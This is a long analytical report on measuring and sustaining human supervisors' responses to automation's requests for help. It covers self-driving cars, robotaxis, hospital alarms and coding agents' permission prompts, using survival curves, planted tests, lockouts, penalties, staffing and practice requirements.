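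Cleaning the data can also remove slow responses. *Predicting Driver Takeover Time in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2021) used average takeover times from hundreds of experimental conditions. All but one of these averages were 8.7 seconds or less, and the researchers excluded the exception, 19.79 seconds, as an outlier. Excluding it is defensible in a model of typical drivers, but an operator who cleaned a log the same way would delete the responses that matter most.

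### Using a survival curve

A survival curve shows the share of requests still unanswered after a given number of seconds. These figures show one possible outcome for each month's 200 requests.

| Seconds since the request | Still unanswered, first month | Still unanswered, later month |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 86% | 86% |
| 20 | 63% | 65% |
| 30 | 35% | 52% |
| 40 | 22% | 45% |
| 50 | 15% | 42% |
| 60 | 10% | 40% |

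The curves for the two months look the same for the first ten seconds, so people answered as many requests promptly in the later month as in the first. The curves separate after 20 seconds. In the first month, most people who hadn't answered by then still did so before the deadline, but in the later month most did not. The area under each curve up to 60 seconds equals the corrected average, which is 27.6 seconds for the first month and 36 seconds for the later one.

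If every request has the same budget, the operator can draw the curve by counting. Otherwise the usual method is the Kaplan-Meier estimate, which works in steps. In the first month, 126 requests were still open at 20 seconds, and people answered 56 of them in the next ten seconds. The other 70, or 56%, stayed open. Multiplying the 63% estimate for 20 seconds by this 56% gives 35% for 30 seconds. An unanswered request with a 30-second budget would count as open until second 30 and then be excluded from later steps.

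This method assumes that people would have answered the requests that end before anyone responds about as quickly as the rest. The assumption fails if a robotaxi solves the easy problems itself and withdraws those requests. The operator should report withdrawn requests as a separate outcome instead of treating them as unanswered or deleting them.

Hospital data show how useful a survival curve can be. In *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time*, Bonafide, Lin and colleagues filmed 36 nurses at a children's hospital and timed their responses to alarms that went off while no clinician was in the room. On the general ward, they compared response times by how many alarms needing no action the patient's monitor had produced in the previous two hours.

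| Earlier alarms needing no action | Time until nurses had answered half | Time until they had answered three quarters |
|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 9.8 minutes | 17.8 minutes |
| 30–79 | 11.6 minutes | 22.4 minutes |
| 80 or more | 8.3 minutes | 57.6 minutes |

Nurses' median response time was shortest for the patients with the most useless alarms, but they took almost an hour or longer to respond to a quarter of those patients' alarms. The last row covers only 58 alarms, so its figures are rough.

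Bonafide and colleagues also excluded 108 alarms because filming ended before the nurse arrived. They could have kept each one as a response that took at least as long as the filming that remained after the alarm. Long waits are the most likely to outlast a recording, so excluding these alarms probably made the nurses look a little faster than they were.

Researchers often compare curves using a Cox model, which estimates how much each of several influences raises or lowers the chance of an answer at any given moment. *Decoding Driver Takeover Behaviour in Conditional Automation with Immersive Virtual Reality* (2024) applied one to drivers' reaction times, with 3.55 seconds as the limit for a safe response. Drivers who had been through a change of control before were more likely to respond safely. In a new system, such practice can hide a loss of attention, because people learn the controls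 while becoming less watchful. An operator should therefore compare people with similar experience.

### Calculating the offset

The response rate doesn't show how much safety the operator has lost. For that, it needs the offset:

offset = 1 − (actual safety gain / gain expected if behavior had not changed)

Suppose the system had no working fallback in its first month, and each of the 20 unanswered requests caused a failure. The operator then adds a fallback that works 95% of the time. If 20 requests a month still went unanswered, there would be one failure, 19 fewer than before. But 80 now go unanswered and four fail, so the reduction is only 16. The increase in unanswered requests has therefore offset 1 − 16/19, or about 16%, of the expected reduction.

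The same change in behavior can matter very little or a great deal, depending on the fallback.

| Fallback works | Failures with 20 unanswered | Failures with 80 unanswered | Offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% of the time | 0.2 | 0.8 | 3% |
| 95% | 1 | 4 | 16% |
| 90% | 2 | 8 | 33% |
| 75% | 5 | 20 | 100% |

The operator should measure the fallback's reliability on real unanswered requests, since people may be skipping the most difficult ones. Real failures are rare, though. Four failures in one month are compatible with a long-run average of about one to ten a month, which puts the offset between roughly 0 and 50%. After a year at the same rate, with 48 failures, the range for the offset narrows to about 10–23%.

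The 16% also leaves out the cost of stops that go as planned. In the earlier model, a failure cost 100 and a completed stop cost 5. Ignoring any harm from answered requests, the 20 original failures cost 2,000 a month. The fallback would have cut the monthly cost to 195 if behavior had not changed. With the change in behavior, the cost falls only to 780, so the change offsets about 32% of the expected reduction.

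### Planting test requests

These calculations assume that every answer is a good one. An operator can test whether people understand what they are answering by planting requests for which it already knows the right response, as Anthropic did with its dangerous commands.

Many airports routinely test whether X-ray screeners notice threats. Screeners rarely see a real bomb or gun, so a system called threat image projection adds a stored picture of one to the image of a passenger's bag. The system records whether the screener caught it, and the screener learns at once that it was a test. Under European Union rules, screeners at many airports who fall below a minimum hit rate must take extra training and pass a test before they resume work.

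The hit rates are high, but they probably overstate the screeners' skill. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports an average hit rate of 88% at one European airport. Fifty-one of the airport's screeners rated 600 of the test images and judged 34% unrealistic. Some weapons seemed to pass through other objects, and others lay where no attacker would hide them. If screeners caught every unrealistic image, their hit rate on the realistic ones would be about 82%.

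The tests still help to compare people. Riz à Porta and colleagues cite evidence that screeners who catch more of the planted images also do better in a separate certification test. Realism depended on where the system placed the threat. Screeners found fault with 65% of the images that showed loose items in a tray but only 8% of those that showed a bag. For a coding agent, a planted command should likewise fit the user's task, or people may learn to recognize the tests rather than dangerous commands.

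Planted tests can also improve the attention they are meant to measure. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, asked students to find rare letters among similar ones. Adding displays that always contained a target raised detection of the other rare targets in all four experiments, in one case from 68% to 76%. This seems to be mainly because people came to expect targets more often. But when the researchers planted only one of two kinds of target, detection of the other kind did not improve.

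Searching for letters is much simpler than judging a command, so the size of the gain may not carry over. But the result gives operators a reason to plant examples of every kind of danger they care about. A company that tests its users only with file deletions may learn nothing about whether they would notice a data leak. If it later stops testing, it can't assume the measured hit rate will last.

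Outsiders have little evidence on how well the method works at airports. Becker and colleagues cite research in which screeners detected more threats at airports that used planted images than at airports that didn't, but they note that performance data from the system are classified.

The tests must also include harmless requests, which Anthropic's comparison left out. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, recommend a standard measure of how well people tell good cases from bad:

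d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 90% becomes 1.28. Someone who refuses 60% of dangerous commands and 5% of harmless ones has a d′ of 1.90. Someone who refuses 90% of dangerous commands and 50% of harmless ones stops more of the dangerous commands but is worse at telling the two apart, with a d′ of 1.28.

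Small tests can't detect small declines. Gan and Gan calculate that if reviewers catch half the errors and wrongly reject 5% of good work, a test with 100 bad and 100 good cases measures d′ with a standard error of about 0.25. If reviewers kept rejecting good work at the same rate, the share of errors they caught would have to fall from 50% to about 25% between two tests of that size before chance became an unlikely explanation.

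A team of 25 programmers would answer about 100 planted prompts a month if each person saw about one a week. At eight seconds per prompt, this would take the team about 13 minutes a month in total. Writing realistic commands takes longer, and the agent must never be able to run them, even if the user approves. Users should also know that tests occur, but not when. Knowing this may change their behavior slightly. In the hospital study, four of the 36 nurses said they had responded faster because they were being filmed.

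Planted requests cause more problems in other systems. A robotaxi company can show its staff a recorded scene with a known answer, but it should do so only when no real car is waiting. In a private car, a planted takeover request is a false alarm that interrupts the driver, exposes them to the risks of a takeover and teaches them that requests may not matter. Testing drivers in a simulator avoids this, as does watching how they handle real requests.

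### Finding out why responses changed

If people answer fewer requests after an operator improves the fallback, the improvement may not be the cause. Gan and Gan discuss a study of doctors who began using AI to help find growths called adenomas during colonoscopies. After the change, the doctors found adenomas in 22.4% of patients examined without AI, down from 28.4% before. They may have lost skill, but they may also have tried less hard or seen different patients, and a before-and-after comparison can't separate these explanations.

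A heavier workload alone can produce a similar decline. Suppose remote staff answer 95% of requests on time when they are free and 70% when they are busy. If the share of requests that reach busy staff rises from 20% to 60%, the overall on-time rate falls from 90% to 80%, even though staff are as responsive as before both when free and when busy.

This effect can be large. HealthExec's *Nurse response times vary with pediatric monitor alarms* reports that nurses with one patient responded in 3.5 minutes, compared with 10.6 minutes for nurses with more than one. Response times also rose by 15% with each hour of the shift, which would roughly triple them over eight hours. An operator who doesn't record workload and time on shift could mistake either pattern for growing reliance on the fallback.

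Habituation seems to depend less on the number of requests than on how informative they are. In a review of hospital alarms, Rayo (2015) found that the literature did not support the total alarm rate as a direct cause of poor responses. The factor most often linked to responses was how informative the alarms were. Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues (2025), in *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department*, analyzed 396,011 alarms at three Swedish hospitals. Staff took a median of 11 seconds to confirm the most serious alarms, and an extra 128 alarms an hour added only about one second. An operator who suspects habituation should therefore check what share of requests needed a person, and whether that share has fallen.

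An operator can isolate the effect of the fallback by introducing it to different groups at different times, in random order. Gan and Gan propose this design, called a stepped-wedge trial, for studying how automated checkers affect human skill. These invented response rates show how it works.

| | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group that gets the new fallback in month 2 | 90% | 79% | 77% |
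| Group that gets it in month 3 | 90% | 87% | 75% |

In month 2, the response rate falls by 11 percentage points with the new fallback and by 3 without it. Habituation, seasonal changes and a general rise in workload should affect both groups, so the fallback probably accounts for the 8-point difference. The comparison in month 3 is less clear because the early group may still be adjusting.

About 200 requests per group would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 90% and 80% if every request were independent. In practice, the operator needs more because requests to the same person tend to have similar outcomes. It should also assign whole teams rather than individuals if colleagues are likely to tell each other about the new fallback.

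A staggered introduction shows whether the fallback changed behavior but can't separate risk compensation from complacency. To separate them, the operator can give everyone the same fallback and the same duty to respond, unlike in the German comparison of Level 3 and Level 4 drivers, and vary only what it tells users about the fallback. Half the users get an accurate description immediately, and the rest get it a month later.

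If the informed users answer more slowly from the next request onward, habituation and workload can't explain the difference. The operator can then ask both groups how often they think the system makes mistakes and how safely they think it would stop. If the groups differ only on the second question, risk compensation is the more likely cause. The operator must not exaggerate the fallback or hide its limits from anyone.

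### Warning signs for an auditor

An auditor usually can't run an experiment and has to work from the operator's records. Any pattern in those records that suggests responses are fading can have an innocent explanation, so the auditor needs a way to check for one.

| Warning sign | Possible innocent explanation | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| The average time of answered requests improves while the fallback ends more requests | The system now sends more requests when nobody is on duty | Survival curves for the same kind of request at the same time of day |
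| The slowest tenth of answers gets slower but the median doesn't | A few employees have too much work | The same figures, separated by person and workload |
| More answers arrive just after the fallback begins | The operator shortened the time budget | Whether the change began after people first experienced a harmless stop |
| People approve long, unusual prompts as quickly as short, routine ones | They had already read the command elsewhere | Results from planted requests, including false alarms |
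| The number of requests falls sharply | The system can handle more problems itself | Changes to permission settings and to the threshold for asking, and whether mistakes have increased |
| The log contains more missing outcomes or excluded outliers | A recording fault | The response rate with all of these counted as unanswered |
| People also respond more slowly to requests that the fallback doesn't cover | Those requests have become more difficult | Harm from these requests, which nothing else will prevent |

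## Choosing how to keep supervisors answering

If people answer too few requests, an operator can penalize them for not answering, make the fallback less dependable, or make requests easier and more worthwhile to answer. Carmakers have the most experience with penalties, partly because regulators require them.

### Alert ladders and lockouts

An alert ladder is a series of warnings that grow stronger until the person responds or the system acts on its own. A lockout then temporarily disables the automated function. UN Regulation No. 171, which covers Level 2 driver assistance, sets a deadline for each step at speeds above 10 km/h. The times here count from when the driver looks away or lets go of the wheel.

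| Step | Eyes off the road | Hands off the wheel |
|---|---|---|
| First request | 5 seconds | 5 seconds, or 10 if the driver is watching the road |
| Stronger request, with sound or vibration | 8 seconds | 15 or 20 seconds |
| Instruction to drive without assistance | 13 seconds | No separate limit |
| The car treats the driver as unavailable | 18 seconds | 25 or 30 seconds |

At 130 km/h, a car covers 650 metres in 18 seconds. If prolonged inattention brings the car to the last step more than once, the manufacturer must disable the system until the driver next starts the car.

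At Level 3, the driver must restart the engine after a single safe stop before using the system again. UNECE, the UN commission that publishes the regulation, sets the same limit no matter how many safe stops have occurred. Restarting takes seconds because the car is already standing still, so for most drivers the main penalty is the stop.

The same regulation also makes answering a little more tiring. When the driver takes over, the car must not switch by itself to Level 2 steering or speed control. This prevents drivers from thinking the car is still doing the work, but it also means they must at first do all the driving.

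These limits may change. GlobalAutoRegs, which tracks vehicle rules, lists a British proposal to clarify when a Level 3 system may turn back on automatically after a new start, which matters most for electric cars because they have no engine to restart. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a Supplement 5 to the 01 series of amendments* (2026) would exempt a lane-keeping system from the Level 3 regulation if it already has approval under the new UN rules for automated driving. A designer therefore can't assume that every future car will have the ten-second wait and the restart.

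GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026) describes a proposal for Level 2 systems that covers periods when the car does not ask the driver to hold the wheel, combined with stronger driver monitoring. Norway objected at a UN meeting that hands-off driving and maneuvers started by the car may make driver assistance too similar to automated driving.

In the United States, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, rates these safeguards. Its *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* says a car should begin to slow down within 35 seconds if the driver stays disengaged. One Nissan system gave a sound and a visual alert after about six seconds but didn't pulse the brakes until about 21 seconds. Seven other systems did not give two kinds of alert within the first 15 seconds. IIHS reasons that a driver who ignores alerts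 for 35 seconds is either in distress or misusing the system. The car usually can't detect which, so a lockout may penalize a driver who was ill.

Tesla's Autopilot and General Motors' Super Cruise both have lockouts. In IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving*, about 40% of users of these two systems said theirs had at some point switched off while they were driving and would not turn back on. Some of these cases may have been technical faults rather than lockouts.

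A lockout that lasts until the end of the trip penalizes drivers unevenly. A driver who ignores the alerts five minutes from home loses five minutes of assistance, while one who ignores them at the start of a three-hour drive loses nearly three hours, even if both caused the same danger. Tesla also suspends Autopilot for days after repeated lockouts, a penalty that depends less on when in the trip the driver ignored the alerts.

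### What drivers learn from the alerts

IIHS and the AgeLab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology lent a 2020 Tesla Model 3 to 14 people who had never used Autopilot or a similar system, and followed each for a month. Electronics360 reports that they drove more than 12,000 miles (19,000 km) with Autopilot on and triggered 3,858 attention warnings, about one every three miles. About half the warnings came while the driver had one hand on the wheel but was not moving it enough for the sensor to detect.

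Drivers responded within about three seconds on average. Only 72 warnings escalated, and 16 of those ended in a lockout. According to IIHS, one driver had 12 of the lockouts and three others had the remaining four, so ten of the 14 drivers had none.

Drivers answered 98% of warnings before they escalated, so the warning system succeeded by response rate. But the number of warnings rose every week while escalations fell, according to IoT World Today's *Study Finds Drivers Distracted by Automated Technology*. Drivers also spent more of the time around each alert disengaged. The longer people used Autopilot, the sooner they took their hands off the wheel again after an alert stopped, according to IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems*.

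The drivers had learned how to pass Autopilot's attention check, which did not require them to look at the road. The Car Guide's *Distracted Drivers Learn to Skirt Limits Set by Partial Automation Systems* explains that Autopilot then relied only on a sensor in the steering wheel, and that a driver could pass the check by nudging the wheel, turning a dial or tapping the turn-signal stalk.

Every driver had the same alerts and the same lockout, so the study can't show how much the lockout added. The driver with 12 lockouts clearly found the penalty bearable. The other drivers may have responded because of the alert sound alone. An experiment could settle this by giving all drivers the same alerts but only half of them the lockout.

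Watching the driver's eyes makes minimal compliance harder but does not rule it out. Under UN Regulation No. 171, a driver counts as attentive again after looking at the road for a sufficient time, which may be as short as 0.2 seconds. Someone who repeatedly looked away for 4.9 seconds and back for 0.2 would never reach the five-second limit for looking away, despite watching the road only 4% of the time. The regulation therefore requires manufacturers to deal with repeated short glances away, for example by requiring a longer look before the driver counts as attentive, but leaves the details to them.

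A designer should decide what counts as a good answer before penalizing supervisors for not answering. Otherwise supervisors will do whatever takes the least effort to avoid the penalty, which for someone supervising a coding agent means approving the command.

### When a penalty is worth its cost

The earlier model shows what a penalty would have to achieve. When the fallback worked 99% of the time and each stop imposed a loss of 15 on other people, the total was 16.5 per request.

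Suppose the supervisor has to pay a charge of 15 for each completed stop. Ignoring a request now costs them

0.99 × (5 + 15) + 0.01 × 100 = 20.8

After subtracting the harm of 1 that remains when they answer, they respond whenever the attention cost is below 19.8, which is true of 99% of requests. The total cost to everybody is

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 20.8 + 9.8 = 11.0

where 9.8 is the average attention cost. The charge is not in this total because whoever receives it gains what the supervisor loses. The 20.8 appears again because it happens to equal the full harm of an ignored request, including the 15 that falls on others.

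A lockout gives the supervisor the same reason to answer, but nobody else gains what the supervisor loses. The table compares the two when each is worth 15 to the supervisor and when each is worth 7.5.

| Penalty for each completed stop | Response rate | Total cost if a stop costs others 15 | Total cost if a stop costs others nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.75% | 16.5 | 5.3 |
| Charge of 7.5 | 62% | 12.4 | 6.7 |
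| Lockout worth 7.5 | 62% | 15.2 | 9.5 |
| Charge of 15 | 99% | 11.0 | 10.9 |
| Lockout worth 15 | 99% | 11.1 | 11.0 |

When stops hurt other people, the full lockout works nearly as well as the full charge because supervisors are almost never locked out. The smaller charge achieves three quarters of the full charge's benefit, but the smaller lockout achieves only about a quarter of the full lockout's. Under the smaller lockout, supervisors still ignore 38% of requests, and nearly every ignored request results in a wasted lockout.

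When stops hurt nobody else, both penalties make the outcome worse. The full lockout raises the total from 5.3 to 11.0, and nearly all of the increase is attention that the supervisor had good reason to save. An operator could easily miss this, because its log would show a 99% response rate and a lockout on one request in a hundred, but not the effort people had spent on requests that the fallback could have handled.

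A penalty can also offset the effect of a mistaken belief. In the earlier model, a supervisor who mistook a 90% fallback for a 99% one had a total cost of 11.8 instead of 9.9. A charge of about 8.6 per stop would lead them to answer as often as a well-informed supervisor, which would lower the total cost to 9.9. A lockout of the same size would raise the total cost to 12.5. Telling the supervisor how often the fallback fails would also lower it to 9.9, without a penalty, if they believed it.

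Penalizing a supervisor for not answering is justified only if the delay could harm someone else or the supervisor is acting on a mistaken belief. A car that stops in a motorway lane could harm the drivers behind it. A robotaxi blocking an ambulance clearly harms whoever needs the ambulance, but the company decides how many staff are on duty, so the company should pay the penalty. A coding agent that waits overnight usually delays only its user, who already loses time. Penalizing that user further would mostly encourage quick approvals.

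Carmakers can't easily fine their customers, which helps to explain why they use lockouts. A city or regulator can charge a company, and the money can pay for some of the disruption. Whoever sets the lockout or charge first has to estimate how much a stop harms other people. If a stop does only 3 units of harm, a charge of 15 makes supervisors put more effort into staying attentive than the prevented harm justifies.

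### Making the automation less dependable on purpose

A designer could leave the fallback unreliable instead of adding a penalty, so that people have to stay alert. The economics paper *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) considers an organization that can give a decision to a person or to an AI system. The AI's choices may be closer to what the organization wants, but the person will study the options only if the effort is likely to matter, and a more reliable AI makes that less likely. An organization that wants the effort may therefore give the person more authority, invest less in the AI's reliability, or even choose a biased AI.

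Dell'Acqua's experiment with recruiters gives this theory some support. Recruiters with the better algorithm were more likely to select the candidate it recommended without further thought, while those with the weaker algorithm learned to work with it and improved. These results came mainly from the more experienced recruiters, so an employer can't rely on expertise alone to prevent overreliance.

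The earlier model supports the same conclusion when stops hurt other people. With a fallback that works only half the time, the supervisor answers every request and the total cost is 11.0, the same as with the good fallback and a matching charge.

But the two options are equal only when everyone can answer. Suppose 2% of requests reach a person who is asleep or ill. The weak fallback fails on half of those, or 10 of every 1,000 requests. With the good fallback and the charge, people leave about 30 of every 1,000 requests unanswered, and the fallback fails on 0.3 of every 1,000. The weak fallback causes more than thirty times as many crashes. The total cost is 12.0 with the weak fallback and 11.2 with the good one.

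The main objection to making a fallback deliberately unreliable is that the danger must be real to motivate people, so someone gets hurt whenever the motivation fails. The recruiters could catch the weaker algorithm's mistakes because they saw every résumé, but a fallback acts when nobody is there to correct it.

Describing a good fallback to supervisors as a bad one would avoid the crashes, but supervisors would waste attention, as the cautious supervisor in the model did. The deception would also last only until they had watched a few harmless stops, and they might then doubt true warnings.

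The research better supports the more limited step of withholding the AI's recommendation until a person who is supposed to judge independently has recorded their own decision. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* calls this pre-commitment. It gives the person a reason to keep thinking without making any safety system worse, but it takes time and works only for decisions a person can make from scratch.

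### How costly stops backfire

The more unpleasant a designer makes it to leave a request unanswered, the more users gain by getting around the penalty. In the model, the penalty of 15 raises the supervisor's own loss from 5.3 to 11.0 per request, so a trick that avoids it saves the supervisor about 5.7 each time. Over a hundred requests, the savings total 570, more than the harm of five failed fallbacks. Some Level 2 drivers already hang weights on their steering wheels to avoid much milder annoyances.

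Optional safeguards are even easier to avoid. In December 2023, Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars in the United States after the federal road safety regulator found that Autopilot did too little to prevent misuse. Tesla issued a software update that added more warnings. According to CarExpert's *study shows how new car safety tech is driving people to distraction*, the regulator later found that drivers had to opt in to some of the changes and could reverse them.

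Users of a coding agent can legally and quickly turn off its permission requests. If a vendor added delays or mandatory explanations to every request, more users would have a reason to turn them all off. The vendor should first estimate how many would do so. For example, if 100 users each catch 14% of dangerous commands and the added friction doubles this to 28%, the total caught would still fall if more than half of the users turned requests off.

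Designers respond to costly stops too. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a robotaxi company loses 5 when a car stops and 100 when it crashes. It should program the car to stop whenever the chance of a crash from going ahead exceeds 5%. If a city charges 15 for each stop, the threshold rises to 20%. If the company also bears only half the cost of a crash, it rises to 40%. The risks at real junctions are far lower, but the proportions would be the same. A city that charges for stops without making companies pay fully for crashes will encourage them to let cars go ahead at higher risk.

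Charging for long waits reduces this problem. The company can avoid the charge by hiring staff or keeping them on call, and it pays nothing when a car stops for ten seconds to check something. The company is still somewhat tempted to have cars keep going, since that also avoids the charge, so the city would also need to see how often cars go ahead while uncertain.

For private cars too, the penalty should depend on the driver leaving a request unanswered, not just on the car stopping. When a severe failure makes the car stop at once, the driver has no time to answer, but the Level 3 regulation still requires them to restart the engine. This does little harm while the penalty is so light. A week's suspension after such a stop would be unfair, and it could make drivers resent a safe stop that had worked correctly.

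### Sending fewer and weightier requests

People have more reason to answer when a request is likely to matter. Suppose a system sends 100 requests and only 20 matter. Ignoring one that matters leads to an expected harm of 14.5, as with the 90% fallback in the earlier model, while ignoring any of the others does no harm. The supervisor can't tell which requests matter without answering them, and answering either kind leaves a harm of 1.

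| Needless requests sent | Average cost of ignoring a request | Response rate | Important requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 2.9 | 9.5% | 1.9 of 20 |
| 20 | 7.25 | 31% | 6.3 of 20 |
| 0 | 14.5 | 67.5% | 13.5 of 20 |

Removing the needless requests makes the supervisor seven times as likely to answer an important one, although they answer only about 40% more requests in total. In this example, the supervisor ignores requests only because they have worked out that most aren't worth their time. Habituation would lower the figures in the first row further.

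Filters make mistakes. If this one also removed five important requests, the supervisor would answer about ten of the remaining 15. That is still far more than 1.9, but the fallback would have to handle the five removed requests without anyone having had a chance to look at them.

For coding agents, an automatic reviewer is one such filter. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* also suggests fixed limits on what an agent may do without approval, and batches in which the agent finishes a logical unit of work and then shows all the changes together. Users reject plans far more often than single commands, which is some reason to ask about larger units. But a careless approval can do more harm with batches, since it may cover thirty changes, and the agent must be able to undo the work it has already done.

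The paper's other suggestions require more thought from the user on each remaining request. An agent could offer several options instead of one to accept or reject, or ask the user what assumption their approval depends on. The paper cites evidence that people tend to dislike systems that reduce their over-reliance, so these measures are best kept for decisions that are rare and hard to undo.

Takeover requests should also include the reason. Bazilinskyy and colleagues put eight professional driving assessors in the back of a car that appeared to drive itself through real traffic jams, with a screen in place of a windshield and a copy of the driver's controls. When prompted to take over, the assessors wanted to know why. The screen was orange for non-urgent requests and red for urgent ones, colors loosely based on the Mercedes-Benz and BMW systems. Two levels let drivers save their fastest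 reactions for urgent requests, if manufacturers reserve red for those requests.

Bazilinskyy and colleagues also cite a review of 129 studies in which people took over faster when the situation was urgent, when the takeover request combined a visual signal with sound or vibration, and when they were not holding a device. The last result shows a gap in the Level 3 regulation, which requires a car to close films and emails on its built-in screens when it issues a takeover request. The car can't close them on the driver's phone.

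Cars that share the steering may keep drivers engaged by giving them something useful to do, without sending extra requests. Some Level 2 systems let the driver make small corrections within the lane, while others switch off when the driver steers. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* found that owners of the first kind were 40–48% less likely to say they would keep their hands off the wheel in situations that make most drivers nervous. However, the owners only reported what they would do, and people who like to steer may choose cars that let them, which could also explain the difference.

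### Giving the job to somebody else

The person who benefits from the automation may be the wrong one to answer its requests. A programmer who wants to finish a feature, for example, gains from every approval. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* recommends that the person who oversees an agent not also benefit when its requests are approved. It also recommends shifts and rotation for long tasks. A company could have one engineer on duty answer overnight requests from everyone's agents. That engineer would be awake and have no deadline that depended on the answer, but would know less about each task and might need longer to judge it.

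A dedicated responder needs a standard to meet, and a limit on long waits works better than an average. In the earlier example of a robotaxi company with 60 requests an hour, the share of requests that wait longer than t hours for a free employee is

P × e^(−(20n − 60)t)

where n is again the number of staff and P the probability that they are all busy. With five staff, the average wait of 21 seconds sounds acceptable, but about 17% of requests wait longer than 30 seconds. A sixth employee reduces this to 6% and a seventh to 2%. A company that promised to pick up 95% of requests within 30 seconds would need seven people, two more than the average might suggest.

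The standard also has to cover surges, or a company could meet it over a year and still fail completely during a power cut. A limit on the longest wait would help, as would a rule that the company must take cars off the road when waits exceed that limit. Because staff can meet any deadline by answering carelessly, the operator should also require a minimum score on planted tests.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* warns that collecting data on attention is a form of workplace surveillance, that an employer may reuse the data to judge performance, and that people will start to try to satisfy the measure. The Tesla drivers did this with the steering sensor.

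Regulators can set standards for the manufacturers of private cars, which can't be staffed with a second person. UN Regulation No. 171 requires manufacturers to report at least once a year how often their Level 2 cars treated a driver as unavailable, and the distance driven with the system on. An authority could use these figures to calculate a rate per million kilometres and compare manufacturers. The regulation doesn't set a maximum rate, and a low rate could mean either that drivers are attentive or that the car's driver monitoring is easy to fool.

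### Letting people practice

People get little practice helping a system that rarely needs help. One remedy is to have the system request help even when it doesn't strictly need it.

DEKRA's *Great Need for Research into Human Takeover from Automated Driving* (2024) describes a test of how a takeover request affects attention. DEKRA, a German vehicle inspection company, and the Technical University of Dresden took 49 people on a 40-minute drive around a test track. The participants believed the car was driving itself, but a safety driver in the passenger seat controlled it with a hidden joystick. The participants read or answered emails, as a Level 3 driver may. After several uneventful laps, some received a takeover request for no apparent reason, and the others received one with the message "sensor malfunction".

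Before the request, participants watched the road and controls 35% of the time. In the ten minutes analyzed after a false request, they did so about 44% of the time, which amounts to less than a minute of extra watching. DEKRA doesn't report how long the effect lasted. Trust in the automation fell overall, with no significant difference between the groups.

The explained request increased attention about as much as the unexplained one, so a designer has no reason to use false alarms if genuine requests or announced drills are enough to maintain attention. A car could offer a practice takeover on an empty stretch of motorway and label it as practice, so that the driver doesn't learn to treat requests as meaningless. It is not known whether an announced drill raises attention as much as an unexpected request.

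The extra watching didn't make the drivers safe. A few minutes later, the car drifted slowly into the oncoming lane without warning, and nobody took over safely and in time. Six people took over slightly late but kept the car from leaving its lane completely, and 40 reacted too late or not at all. Every participant had already received a request to take over, so the test can't show whether they did better than people who hadn't. With a clear request, people had their hands on the wheel after 5.1 seconds on average, although four apparently made no attempt to take control.

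The evidence is better for practice as a way to maintain skill. Bazilinskyy and colleagues cite two studies on real roads in which people took over faster with repeated rides. Gan and Gan describe research on 126 airline pilots in which recent flying was a better predictor than total experience of how well they flew a manual approach.

Skill also affects how often supervisors answer. In the earlier model, if the harm remaining after an answer rose from 1 to 5 because a supervisor lacked practice, a supervisor with a 99% fallback would answer fewer than 5% of requests instead of about 25%, because their help would hardly improve on the fallback.

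Gan and Gan use a model to show how a better automated checker can leave the people behind it less able to catch errors. In their illustration, an organization with an excellent checker catches 99.3% of errors while the checker works, compared with 86.8% for one with a poor checker. But the first organization stops practicing, so when the checkers fail, it initially catches only 21.5% of errors, while the second catches 75.0%. The gap shrinks to six percentage points within ten periods of retraining, too late to help in a failure that lasts one period. Keeping enough skill to catch half the errors during any failure would raise the first organization's costs by about 15%. As an emergency measure, reviewers could become more suspicious. Rejecting 20% of good work instead of 5% would raise the share of errors they catch from 21.5% to 50.6%.

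These figures come from assumptions rather than observations of organizations, but some regulators already require minimum practice. American nuclear reactor operators must work at least seven eight-hour or five 12-hour shifts every quarter to keep an active license. Those who fall short must complete 40 supervised hours before they resume. Airline pilots must have made three takeoffs and landings in the same type of aircraft in the previous 90 days.

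An operator of robotaxis or coding agents could set a similar minimum, such as ten realistic requests per person every quarter, and should start before skills fall. Gan and Gan calculate that if training takes four periods to have an effect and people lose 10% of their ability each period, a team needs to begin 37% above the required level to avoid dropping below it.

### Matching the remedy to the cause

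| Why responses fade | Remedy | Evidence | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk compensation that harms other people | A charge equal to the harm, or a lockout strong enough that people rarely incur it | The model; IIHS found that drivers answered alerts sooner but did the minimum | Users evade the penalty, and designers avoid stopping |
| Risk compensation that harms nobody else | None | In the model, a full lockout doubles the total cost | The response rate stays low |
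| A mistaken belief that the fallback is safer than it is | Accurate figures on how often it fails | The model | People may not believe the figures or may stop using the system |
| Complacency | Occasional genuine requests or announced practice | DEKRA measured a rise in watching from 35% to 44%, but most drivers still missed a silent error | Interruptions, and some risk in each takeover |
| Habituation | Fewer requests, each with a reason and a level of urgency | Hospital studies link responses to how informative alarms are | The filter may remove requests that matter |
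| Incapacity | Monitoring, a second person who can answer, and a good fallback | UN rules require monitoring in cars; staffing calculations for remote help | Cost, loss of privacy and false alarms |
| Overloaded staff | A limit on long waits, with more staff or fewer vehicles in a surge | Staffing calculations | Hurried answers, unless the operator also tests their quality |
| Approval without reading | Fewer prompts, planted tests, and approval by someone with no stake in the result | Anthropic's testers approved most planted commands; nobody has compared these remedies in real projects | Slower work, and users who turn prompts off |
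| Loss of skill | A minimum amount of practice | Studies of pilots, and rules for pilots and reactor operators | Time away from productive work |
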